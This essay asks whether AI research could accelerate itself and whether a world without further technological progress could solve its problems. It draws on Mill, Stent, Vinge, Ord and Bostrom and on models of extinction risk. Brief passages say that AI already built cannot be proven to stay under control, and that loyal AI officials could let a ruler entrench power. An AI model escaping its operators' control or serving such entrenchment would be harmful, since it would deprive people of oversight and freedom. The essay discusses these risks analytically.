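Reports of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported a gain of roughly four times for Claude Mythos Preview, and the amount of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The pace at which Anthropic's models improve rose much less, to 1.9 times the earlier rate by METR's estimate.

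METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled. The faster period had also lasted only about a year, too short to show that a doubling would be sustained. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

A speed-up of this size does not show that $r$ is above 1, because it could come from a one-time gain in productivity, or from a company hiring more people or buying more computers. In Burtsev's basic model, extra people and computers make research faster without affecting whether improvements in AI amplify one another.

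People could also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice when a self-sustaining acceleration begins. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months. If AI did all the research and $r$ were 1.07, it would take about 15 doublings, or more than five years from this starting pace, for the doubling time to fall by half. The recent speed-up at Anthropic was much faster, so it probably reflects AI taking over more of the work, which can continue only until AI does all of it. The speed-up therefore gives little indication of what $r$ will be afterwards.

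### Measurements that would narrow the range

More accurate data on how fast AI software becomes more efficient would help most in predicting whether an explosion will occur. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

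AI companies already have much of the necessary information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing power they use to train their models, which outsiders have had to guess since 2024. They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on spending to run AI researchers, although such data would show how quickly the automated workforce is growing.

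It is harder to find out what extra researchers can achieve if they can't run extra experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI researchers instead of people would reduce the cost. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but managers have experience choosing between staff and computing power every year.

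Data from a single company could still be misleading. Burtsev shows that companies can jointly sustain an acceleration that none of them could sustain alone, because they learn from one another's discoveries. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Either company alone would look well below the threshold of 1, but together they would be at 1.1.

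The most direct test would be to give AI researchers a fixed set of computers, have them make their own software more efficient without human help, and time each doubling of efficiency. If $r$ were 0.45, each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last, and the slowdown would be obvious after three or four doublings. If $r$ were 2.5, each would take about a third less time than the last. The test could hardly distinguish 0.95 from 1.07, but those two values would give nearly the same result over the first thousandfold improvement.

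## Could a world without further progress solve its existing problems?

The estimates of how fast research gets harder allow for a plateau, at least if computing power also stops growing. Suppose that all technology has stopped advancing. Nobody invents anything new or improves existing devices, but people can still build more of them, take them to places that lack them and change the laws on their use. This is a much stronger assumption than a halt in the ability of individual AI systems, because other technology could still improve after such a halt.

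Whether people could solve a problem without further progress would depend on why it has lasted. Some problems persist because a known remedy has not reached everyone who needs it. Others persist because people cannot agree on what to do, or do not trust one another to do it. Ageing and many diseases persist because nobody knows how to stop them.

### Remedies that have not reached people

The deaths of young children are the clearest case of a problem that persists because existing remedies don't reach the people who need them. According to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), an estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, and proven, low-cost measures could have prevented most of those deaths. These measures include vaccines, treatment for severe malnutrition and skilled care at birth. The leading infectious diseases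 cause 54% of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa but only 9% in Europe and Northern America. African countries could close most of that gap without a scientific discovery.

The United Nations report *Levels and trends in child mortality* (UN IGME, 2026) projects that another 27.3 million young children will die between 2025 and 2030, about 4.6 million a year, if death rates keep falling at the current pace. Health services could save most of them with existing tools, so child deaths could fall greatly even after technology stopped advancing.

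Halting technological progress would not make the world solve its existing problems. The decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60% since 2015, while technology kept advancing quickly. WHO points to conflict and pressure on health budgets, neither of which has much to do with the pace of invention.

Remedies can also stop working. Drug resistance is one of the reasons WHO gives for continuing malaria deaths. Parasites evolve to survive drugs and mosquitoes evolve to survive insecticides, so countries need new drugs and insecticides just to keep the death rate from rising. Careful use would keep existing drugs effective for longer, but probably not forever. Without new drugs, some diseases that doctors can now cure would slowly become incurable again.

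### Problems that need agreement

Engineers know how to dismantle nuclear warheads, but governments keep thousands of them because none can be sure its rivals would disarm too. A scientific discovery would not necessarily change that. Overfishing continues for a similar reason, since a crew that holds back may only leave more fish for the next boat.

Many useful reforms depend more on political support than on new technology. The forum post *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* lists several, including looser occupational licensing, land value taxes, and markets in which people bet on the effects of a policy. But it also lists life extension, genetic engineering and better space travel, so the future it describes includes technological progress even without AGI.

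New technology often makes it easier for governments to agree, and a world without further progress would lose that help. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they could tighten the limits later partly because manufacturers had developed substitutes. Cheaper solar panels have similarly made it easier to agree to cut carbon emissions, because a country that burns less coal now gives up less than it once did. The panels would remain if progress stopped, but nobody would find a cheaper way to make cement or fly long distances without emissions, so governments would have to agree to pay more for both or to use less.

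### Problems that need new knowledge

Doctors can treat many diseases of old age, but they cannot stop people from ageing. A forum post signed H.F. proposed accepting ageing permanently. In the world it describes, nobody ever develops AGI, and everyone dies within about a hundred years of birth for at least the next 10,000 years. H.F. argued that the best way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it, but added a note in January 2024 that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic.

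If a cure for ageing is possible, a halt to progress would deny it to a great many people. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, some 1.3 trillion people would be born over those 10,000 years, and all of them would grow old and die. Continued progress might save them, but nobody knows how likely that is. Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far above the human level might be unable to cure ageing.

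Even without further progress, people could do a lot with what is already known. Average life expectancy is about 73 years worldwide and about 84 in the longest-lived countries. If the rest of the world caught up, the average person would live about eleven years longer without any new medicine.

### Mill's stationary state

The hope that society could keep improving after its economy stopped growing is much older than AI. Adam Smith assumed that most people would be poor and insecure in a country whose wealth no longer grew. John Stuart Mill disagreed in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He thought the "stationary state", in which capital and population stay constant, would on the whole be a considerable improvement on the England of his day. He wrote that the best condition for human nature is one in which, "while no one is poor, no one desires to be richer".

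Mill expected as much room as ever for moral and social progress. He thought people would be more likely to achieve it because they would no longer be absorbed in getting ahead of one another. In his view, only poor countries still needed to produce more, while rich ones needed to share their wealth better. He suggested limiting how much anyone could inherit.

He also insisted that people have fewer children. If output were fixed and the population grew by 1% a year, income per person would halve in about 70 years. That condition is easier to meet now than in 1848, because birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population constant.

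Mill's stationary state differs from a halt in technology because he expected inventors to keep improving machines. He hoped the improvements would finally be used to shorten the working day instead of to increase wealth. Without new inventions, people could work less only by producing less. If workers moved from a five-day week to a four-day one and produced no more per hour, output would fall by a fifth. Rich countries could afford this, but poor ones could not. Mill gives good reasons to think that moral progress does not require growing wealth, but he does not show that it can happen without new technology.

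He also conceded that a country must not fall far behind its neighbours if it wants to stay independent. If discoveries ran out, they would run out for every country, so no rival could pull ahead by inventing something. If people instead chose to stop looking for them, each government would need some assurance that the others had stopped too.

Post-growth economists hold a similar view today. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that rich countries should pursue well-being within environmental limits and stop treating economic growth as a goal. It favors adopting new technology selectively and argues that technology cannot make society sustainable without social change. One of its premises, that extra income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs, is disputed. Matthew Killingsworth's 2021 study of employed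 Americans found that happiness kept rising with income well beyond that point, although each extra dollar added less than the one before.

### Stent's golden age

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent (1969), in *The coming of the Golden Age*, predicted that progress would end because it had succeeded. In a pair of reviews, the Caltech professors Dickerson and Delbruck set out his argument that insecurity drives people to master the world, and that they pass this drive on to their children. Technology makes life secure, so he thought the drive would weaken with each generation. Stent expected progress to stop within decades. Most people would then live at leisure, a little as he imagined Polynesians did, while a few kept the economy running.

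Stent also thought that scientific progress was nearing its end, because chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left and physics would become too expensive and too remote from ordinary concerns. This was a poor forecast for biology, where researchers learned within a few years to cut and join DNA from different species, and later to read whole genomes. As Delbruck noted, Stent also assumed that affluence would soon spread around the world. More than fifty years later, millions of children still die each year for lack of basic care.

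Dickerson objected that Stent had overlooked the closest historical parallel. Farming freed people from the daily search for food about 11,000 years ago, and most of them did not spend the extra time idly. Some became craftsmen, and their descendants built cities and invented writing.

The same history supports part of Stent's vision. Dickerson points out that farming methods changed little for thousands of years after the first crops and animals were domesticated, yet people built all of urban, literate civilisation on that base. Law, philosophy and organised government developed while most people ploughed much as their ancestors had. Society can therefore progress a great deal with nearly static farm technology, but that progress can leave most people behind. As late as 1700 the great majority, even in Europe, were peasants whose way of life an early farmer would have recognised.

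Modern technology could support a far more comfortable plateau than ploughs and oxen did. But Stent's golden age requires people to be satisfied with what they have and to avoid war. If progress stopped because discoveries ran out, many people would still want more.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity should at some point deliberately take its time. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord describes humanity first reaching "existential security", a condition in which its long-term potential is safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It then spends a long period working out what kind of future would be best, which Ord calls the Long Reflection.

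A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, mentions a long reflection of perhaps tens of thousands of years. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* cites MacAskill's 2018 suggestion of perhaps a million. The argument for waiting is that some decisions, such as how to settle other star systems, may be irreversible. If the future could last billions of years, a delay of a few thousand would matter little compared with a permanent mistake.

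The proposal has demanding conditions. The risk of permanent disaster must already be very low and must stay low. Nobody may take an irreversible step before the reflection is over, even if acting first would bring them great power. People must also remain free to criticise the prevailing opinion, or they might spend ten thousand years defending their first answer. These conditions don't require technological progress to stop, and Ord expects it to continue in most areas.

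A halt to progress would help with one of these conditions, because nobody could settle the galaxy prematurely without being able to build the ships. But it would not bring existential security, because nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens would still exist.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that the steps can happen in the proposed order. To remove nearly all the risk, people might have to create a world government or settle other planets, which are the kinds of decision they were supposed to reflect on first. This is a serious objection to a perfectly safe starting point, but a weaker one to the general idea. Governments can make some safety measures temporary, for example through treaties that expire unless renewed, though space settlement would be much harder to undo.

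### Cheaper AI at the same level of ability

If only the ability of AI systems levelled off, the cost of running them could keep falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. A job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. After ten years it would cost

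$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^{10}} \approx \$954$$

Village clinics and small schools could then afford work that only governments and the largest companies can afford now. Genewein and colleagues compare this change to the industrial revolution and call it "Cognitive Industrialization". They list recent projects that anyone might be able to repeat cheaply, such as searching for new uses for existing drugs or translating a program of 500,000 lines into another language. In another project on the list, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, and drafted patches for them. An attacker could use the same ability to break in.

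But the fall in cost is itself technological progress, because it depends on engineers designing better chips and researchers finding more efficient algorithms. If that work stopped after five years, the billion-dollar job would cost about $1 million and get little cheaper after that. If it stopped today, the cost might still fall for a while as companies replaced old chips with the best existing ones and competition cut their profits. Nobody has shown that these gains would come close to a millionfold.

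Genewein and colleagues add that prices may fall more slowly than they calculated, because developers might use much of the extra computing power for research or simulation. Cheap AI would also be of limited use where physical supplies are short. It could help a nurse diagnose a child's pneumonia, but the child would still need antibiotics and perhaps oxygen. Existing AI could help a lot where patients lack a diagnosis or officials lack a plan.

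### Stagnant incomes and harder politics

The economist Benjamin Friedman gave the best-known argument that growth makes people kinder. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), he observes that people judge their standard of living against their own past and against other people. When most of them live better than they used to, they worry less about whether a neighbour or an immigrant is catching up. When incomes stagnate, they can succeed only by getting ahead of others. Friedman argues that societies then become less tolerant, less generous to the poor and less committed to democracy.

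He draws his evidence from history. For example, he connects weak US growth in the 1880s and early 1890s with hostility to immigrants and the spread of racial segregation laws. He accepts that the Great Depression was an exception, since Americans responded to it with the New Deal, a large expansion of public support. In Germany, the same depression helped bring Hitler to power. Hard times can make a bad political response more likely, but they evidently do not determine it.

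Stagnation also makes redistribution harder. A government can give the poor most of the gains from a growing economy while everybody else gets somewhat richer too. If the economy does not grow, the government must take from one group whatever it gives to another. The fairer distribution of wealth that Mill wanted would therefore be hardest to achieve in a stationary state, although he thought that state suited it best.

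These effects would arrive much later in poor countries than in rich ones, because poor countries could keep growing by adopting technology that rich countries already have. A country with a tenth of a rich country's income, growing by 5% a year, would need about 47 years to catch up.

Mill and Friedman disagree about whether people can stop caring so much about their place relative to others. Japan gives Mill some support, because it has remained a peaceful democracy even though real wages have barely risen since the mid-1990s. But Japan is only one country, and its people continued to benefit from new technology. No modern society has lived through a century in which neither incomes nor technology improved.

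### Lock-in, depletion and conflict over existing AI

Bad institutions might also last longer if technology stood still. New technologies have often weakened those in power, as when printing made it harder for the Church to control what people read. A dictator who had mastered every existing means of surveillance would not have to worry that a new invention would weaken the regime.

Static technology alone would not make a regime permanent, since ancient dynasties often fell while farming hardly changed. Rulers died, their heirs quarrelled and their soldiers changed sides. AI that had reached the human level could remove some of these weaknesses. AI officials would not age, and a ruler could copy the loyal ones. If they were cheap enough to run, they could read every message in the country. A ruler who controlled enough computers could achieve this kind of lock-in without further progress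 in AI.

Well-meant institutions could become permanent too. A world authority set up to prevent disasters might also suppress the criticism that would reveal its mistakes. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with MacAskill, warns of "baking in errors we can't yet see".

Resource depletion would be a slower problem. Suppose products last 20 years and a society recovers 90% of the metal in them each time it recycles them. After ten rounds, or 200 years, only 35% of the original metal would still be in use. Miners would have to replace the rest from increasingly poor ores, without better mining methods. Energy is less of a worry, because today's solar technology could supply far more than people use now, provided manufacturers had enough materials to replace old panels.

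The effect on the environment is harder to predict. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which are estimates of how much disturbance natural systems can safely absorb. They also argue that efficiency gains often fail to reduce total damage because cheaper production leads people to produce and consume more. A halt to progress would prevent both the efficiency gains and this response to them, but it would not reduce the damage from present levels of consumption.

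People would also have to live with the AI they had already built. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) describes a world where AI stalls slightly below the level of a very capable person. The AI can do most office jobs, so companies stop hiring for them. Young people spend much of their time with artificial friends and endless personalised videos, and the Chinese government uses the same technology to spread propaganda. The story is an illustration, and its writers expect to be wrong about the details, but it makes a plausible case that AI could cause great harm without getting any more intelligent, because people would still be finding uses for it years after it stopped improving.

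Rival countries might become less afraid of a sudden breakthrough by the other side, but they could still compete over how many AIs they could run. If their AIs were equally capable, the country with the most chips and electricity could run the most AI analysts, engineers and hackers, so conflict might shift to factories, power stations and the supply of minerals.

### Vinge's three futures

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described three ways history could go if technology never produced minds greater than human ones. He still thought such minds were the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In the alternative, the "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers never learn to exploit faster hardware. Large software projects collapse, demand for better chips disappears and Moore's law fails, even though physics would have allowed it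 to continue.

That explanation has aged badly, since AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it. The futures themselves do not depend on it:

| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| A Return to MADness | Environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation. One "bad afternoon" destroys civilisation, and the survivors slowly die out. |
| The Golden Age | Population settles peacefully at around three billion. Education and good communication make people more tolerant, and living standards are high everywhere. |
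| The Wheel of Time | Civilisation falls or staggers after a disaster, recovers and meets another, over and over. |

(MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker in return.)

Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was the most plausible of the three scenarios, but he admitted that people know almost nothing about how deep such collapses would be or how long they would last, so his ranking is an informed guess. His Golden Age includes research on keeping old people youthful, so it too depends on some new knowledge.

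The three futures begin with roughly the same technology. Whether people end up in the Golden Age or the ruins depends on how they handle weapons, education and the environment, and partly on luck. A halt in progress does not by itself make the peaceful outcome more likely. Vinge thought it might make humanity less likely to survive the century, because the threats from war and scarce resources would remain.

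### What a halt would change by itself

A halt would help most with problems caused by the speed of change. A law that took ten years to pass would still fit the technology it was written for. Workers could learn a trade without fearing that a new machine would make it useless, at least once companies had finished adopting existing machines. Vinge cites a joke, Edelson's Law, that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially. With no new inventions to absorb, researchers might have time to find some of the insights they had missed in existing data. Governments would also have fewer new weapons to worry about.

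A halt to technological progress would do little to help children who lack vaccines or countries that distrust each other's arsenals. Those problems could get better or worse, depending on what people did. The halt would directly harm efforts that need new knowledge, such as stopping ageing or replacing drugs that no longer work. It would probably also worsen disputes over income and make scarce materials harder to replace.

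In the hopeful accounts, calm comes mostly from something other than the halt in progress. Mill relies on limits to inheritance and on smaller families, Stent on the avoidance of war, and Ord on security from permanent disaster. Vinge's Golden Age needs education and tolerance. A halt would give people more time to build such institutions and would keep new inventions from making them obsolete. But it would not make anyone build them, and stagnant incomes could make voters less willing to pay for them.

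Deliberately halting technological progress would require strong institutions before the halt began, because every country would have to trust the others to comply or force them to. Governments able to enforce such an agreement for centuries could probably also agree to limit nuclear weapons and pay for children's vaccines, and they could do both without stopping research.

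## Would the largest threats stay beyond human reach?

No country has a spacecraft ready to deflect a large comet, and nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting. If technology stopped advancing, people might never be able to control some dangers of this size. But they would also invent no new weapons, so it's unclear whether a halt would make humanity more or less likely to survive.

### Staying ahead of new problems

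Willems thinks humanity's greatest accomplishment has been staying ahead of its own problems. When growing populations strained food supplies, health and energy, people invented fertiliser, sanitation and many ways to produce and store power. He fears that a plateau would end this run, and that people would keep dying of disease and never get far from Earth.

These examples show that invention solved past problems, but many of those problems came from growth. A population that stays the same size does not need more food every decade. Other problems would keep arising even without growth, because germs evolve and mines run out.

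In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch makes a more general argument about problems that nobody foresees. He argues that every static society, by which he means one whose ideas hardly change, eventually meets a problem that its customs cannot handle. His main example, summarised in the blog post *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* (2021), is Easter Island. The islanders felled their trees faster than new ones grew. When this caused trouble, they built more and bigger statues, which used up the remaining trees sooner.

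Easter Island is a doubtful example. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed DNA from 15 ancient islanders and found no sign that the population had collapsed before Europeans arrived.

However, the argument doesn't depend on the island. Deutsch holds, as quoted in the reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. If so, a halt at technological maturity would do almost no harm, because people could already prevent nearly every preventable danger. But a halt near today's level would leave many solvable problems unsolved.

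A society without new technology would also not necessarily be static in Deutsch's sense. Its members could still criticise their leaders, change their laws and put old tools to new uses, such as using quarantine against an unfamiliar disease. They would be in trouble only if a problem needed a tool that nobody had invented.

### Risks of staying and risks of moving

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of danger. A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts, so total exposure grows with time. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, one of which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect them. A step risk comes with a single transition and ends when the transition does. Taking twice as long over it does not generally double the danger. The entry's clearest example is the development of advanced AI.

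A halt would prolong the state risks but avoid any future step risks. Stopping looks attractive if most of the danger lies in future steps. An EA Forum post suggests that most of it does, because human activity causes most of the risk to humanity's survival and human-made risks tend to be step risks.

This inference is shaky because a step can create a lasting state risk. Inventing the atomic bomb was a step, but people have lived with the danger of nuclear war ever since. Building an AI that people could not fully control would also create a continuing danger.

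*Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that he considers the state risks of a world without advanced AI low compared with the step risk of building it. It also summarises Kenzi Amodei's disagreements with Bostrom. Amodei raises the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that might explain why astronomers see no other civilisations. If civilisations usually die out before they can spread through space, ordinary dangers may be greater than they look. But the obstacle could also lie in the distant past, since life might hardly ever begin, so the absence of visible civilisations is weak evidence about the future.

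### How long people could last at a constant risk

Suppose the probability of extinction in any one year is $p$, and that it never changes. If $p$ is small, the probability of surviving for $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-pt}$$

The odds of survival fall to one half after $\ln 2 / p$ years, or about $0.69/p$.

The long survival of the human species puts an upper limit on $p$ for natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. If the risk had been 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. The genus *Homo* is two million years old, and it would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting that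 long if the yearly risk had been 1 in 870,000.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Even odds of survival after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 603,000 years |
| 1 in 87,000 | 98.9% | 60,000 years |
| 1 in 14,000 | 93% | 9,700 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 693 years |

The first three rows are upper limits, so the true natural risk is probably lower.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used several models to test whether survivorship bias makes the limits too low, since only species that survive can measure their own history. In the simplest model, where a species becomes able to do science through a single chance event, even an extreme bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. A short-lived species that became able to do science would usually have done so early, and so would have only a short history to measure. The limits fail only if a species must wait a nearly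 fixed time of almost 200,000 years before it can do science, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

The same method gives almost no information about human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and people would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long even with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35, so the record rules out only enormous risks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a figure of about 1 in 1,000 for the present human-made risk, to match the one the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in a 2007 study of climate policy. Because Stern's figure was an assumption, the last row of the table shows what such a risk would mean and is not an estimate of how long people have left.

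Uncertainty about $p$ also makes long survival more likely than it would be if $p$ were known to equal its average. Suppose the yearly risk is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, with equal probability. The average is about 1 in 2,000, and a yearly risk fixed at that level would give people an 8% chance of lasting 5,000 years. With the uncertainty, their chance is 48%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is 1 in 100,000.

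Extinction from natural causes is a minor worry during a plateau of a few centuries. Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, the risk over 300 years is about 2%. Human-made dangers could matter far more.

### What people can already do

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would end the species only if it killed virtually everyone, everywhere people live, and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

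If technology stopped, only the threats whose remedies no one knows how to build would clearly stay out of reach. Other threats have remedies that governments have not paid for or agreed to use.

| Threat | Means known but not fully deployed | No means in sight |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Telescopes to find the rest, spacecraft to deflect them | Deflecting a very large one at short notice |
| Long-period comets | Earlier detection, interceptors kept ready | Deflecting a large one found months before impact |
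| Supervolcanoes | Food stocks, food that needs little sunlight | Preventing the eruption |
| The brightening Sun | None needed for hundreds of millions of years | A lasting sunshade or a second home |
| Nuclear war | Inspected disarmament, safer launch procedures | Reliable defence against a large attack |
| Engineered pandemics | Early detection, protective equipment, controls on DNA synthesis | A defence that works against any pathogen |
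| AI already built | Limits on access, monitoring, repair of security flaws | Proof that a capable system will stay under control |

### Threats from nature

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about half an hour, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Rock thrown off by the crash gave the asteroid a much bigger push than the spacecraft alone could have. Some boulders flew off sideways, so engineers still can't predict exactly how another asteroid would respond. The European Space Agency launched a probe, Hera, in 2024 to examine the result up close.

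DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. An asteroid on course for Earth might have to move by roughly the planet's radius, 6,400 kilometres. Ignoring the Sun's gravity, a push of that size would move it about 850 kilometres in ten years and far enough in 75. The Sun's gravity can make the shift several times larger, and engineers could send several heavier spacecraft, but they would still need to find the asteroid decades in advance.

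Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none of those is likely to hit Earth within the next century. By 2025 they had found fewer than half of those over 140 metres. In December 2024 they discovered an asteroid about 60 metres wide, 2024 YR4, two days after it had passed Earth. They briefly estimated a 3% chance that it would hit in 2032, until further observations ruled that out. An asteroid that size could destroy a city but not a civilisation. Finding the remaining asteroids would take money but no new scientific discovery, because the telescope technology already exists.

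Long-period comets are much harder to stop. They fall towards the Sun from far beyond the planets, and astronomers usually find them only months or a few years before they arrive. Comet Siding Spring passed very close to Mars in October 2014, 22 months after its discovery. NASA spent more than four years designing and building DART. To stop a comet heading for Earth, a government would probably need to have powerful interceptors ready, perhaps carrying nuclear explosives, before anyone had seen it. Engineers could try to build them with present technology, though nobody has tested one. Present technology may be unable to stop a comet several kilometres wide with only a few months' warning, but such impacts are extremely rare.

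Supervolcanoes erupt more often, perhaps once every 17,000 years on average, with a wide margin of error. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have suggested cooling the magma under Yellowstone by pumping water through the surrounding rock. They estimated this cooling could take tens of thousands of years, so another supervolcano would probably erupt first. People could still prepare for the worst effect, several years of failed harvests. World grain stocks would last only a few months. Governments could store more, and companies can already grow edible bacteria without sunlight, though not yet nearly enough to feed the world. Humanity survived the eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago with stone tools, so the next supervolcanic eruption would be much more likely to kill billions of people than to end the species.

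The Sun will eventually become a threat. It brightens by about 1% every 100 million years, and in roughly a billion years its heat may boil away or otherwise remove the oceans. People with today's technology could not stop this. But if their yearly risk of extinction from other causes were even 1 in 870,000, they would almost certainly die out long before then.

### Threats that people have made

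Nine countries hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from a Cold War peak of about 70,000. Most of that reduction came from decisions to dismantle weapons, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a nuclear war between the two countries could cause famines that killed more than five billion people. Billions might still survive, so a nuclear war could be the worst event in history without causing extinction.

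An engineered pandemic might be worse because it could spread to places that no army would attack. Most of the obvious defences already exist. Laboratories can test waste water for unfamiliar genetic sequences, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and good respirators block viruses that have no vaccine. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. It also suggests background checks in some laboratories and licences for amateurs.

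A halt might help the defenders here, because they could spend decades installing respirators, sensors and air filters without facing new kinds of weapon. But existing methods would also spread to more people, and a released pathogen could keep evolving. Doctors' ability to respond would depend on how strict the halt was. Vaccine makers can often adapt an existing design to a new virus, and it is debatable whether the result counts as a new invention. If a halt ruled this out, people would lose one of their best defences.

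AI that people had already built would be a separate danger. Developers can take a dangerous model off their own servers, but they cannot recall it once thousands of people have copied it. They can monitor how customers use a model and repair the security flaws it finds, but they have no method for proving that a highly capable system will do what its operators want in every situation. If research stopped before anyone found one, people would have to rely on imperfect safeguards from then on, which would turn AI's step risk into a state risk.

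### Why stopping might be dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Their subject is existential catastrophe, which means extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In their simplest model, the yearly risk $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. The total risk that people face is then

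$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\, dA$$

and their chance of surviving forever is $e^{-X}$. The denominator is the speed of progress. If people move through a dangerous stretch of technology twice as fast, they face half as much risk there. If they stop, the yearly risk stays the same forever, $X$ becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that existential risk could eventually fall because richer people want more safety, since an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose. In their main model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up to reduce the risk. At first the planner gives up nothing, and new technology raises the risk. Later the planner gives up enough to make the risk fall. They call this path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries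 get richer.

In their numerical example, the yearly risk is now about 0.1%. It peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years and then slowly declines, so humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The example counts less strongly against stopping than the general result suggests. If people stopped today and the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, they would have a 65% chance of surviving the next 430 years. They would also be safer than under continued progress for at least the first few decades, while progress would still be raising the risk. Continued progress is clearly better only if the centuries after that matter a lot. For a planner who cares mainly about the next few generations, the example supports a halt.

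Slowing down can eventually be as bad as stopping. With the values in the example, catastrophe becomes certain unless, in the long run, technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. That means growing by more than 0.5% a year after 1,000 years, and by more than 0.05% a year after 10,000.

MacAskill reached a similar conclusion with less mathematics in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He worried that technology might stall in an "unsustainable state", where people had the means to destroy themselves but not to protect themselves. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had to burn coal and oil until the supply ran out, with no modern solar panels or nuclear reactors to replace them. He compared humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stay still and must reach the top to be safe.

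The comparison assumes that there is a top and that the climber can reach it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner openly make the same assumption, that better technology eventually brings the risk close to zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. In an early version of their paper, Aschenbrenner warned that this might happen if a larger economy creates much more danger and research gets harder very quickly.

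### Why continuing might be dangerous

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

Bostrom illustrates this with a different history of the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a government can easily get, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. If anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, and they could hardly have removed all the glass from the world. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, and he describes a harsh police state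 as the optimistic outcome.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone opposes, and they cannot reliably work together to solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

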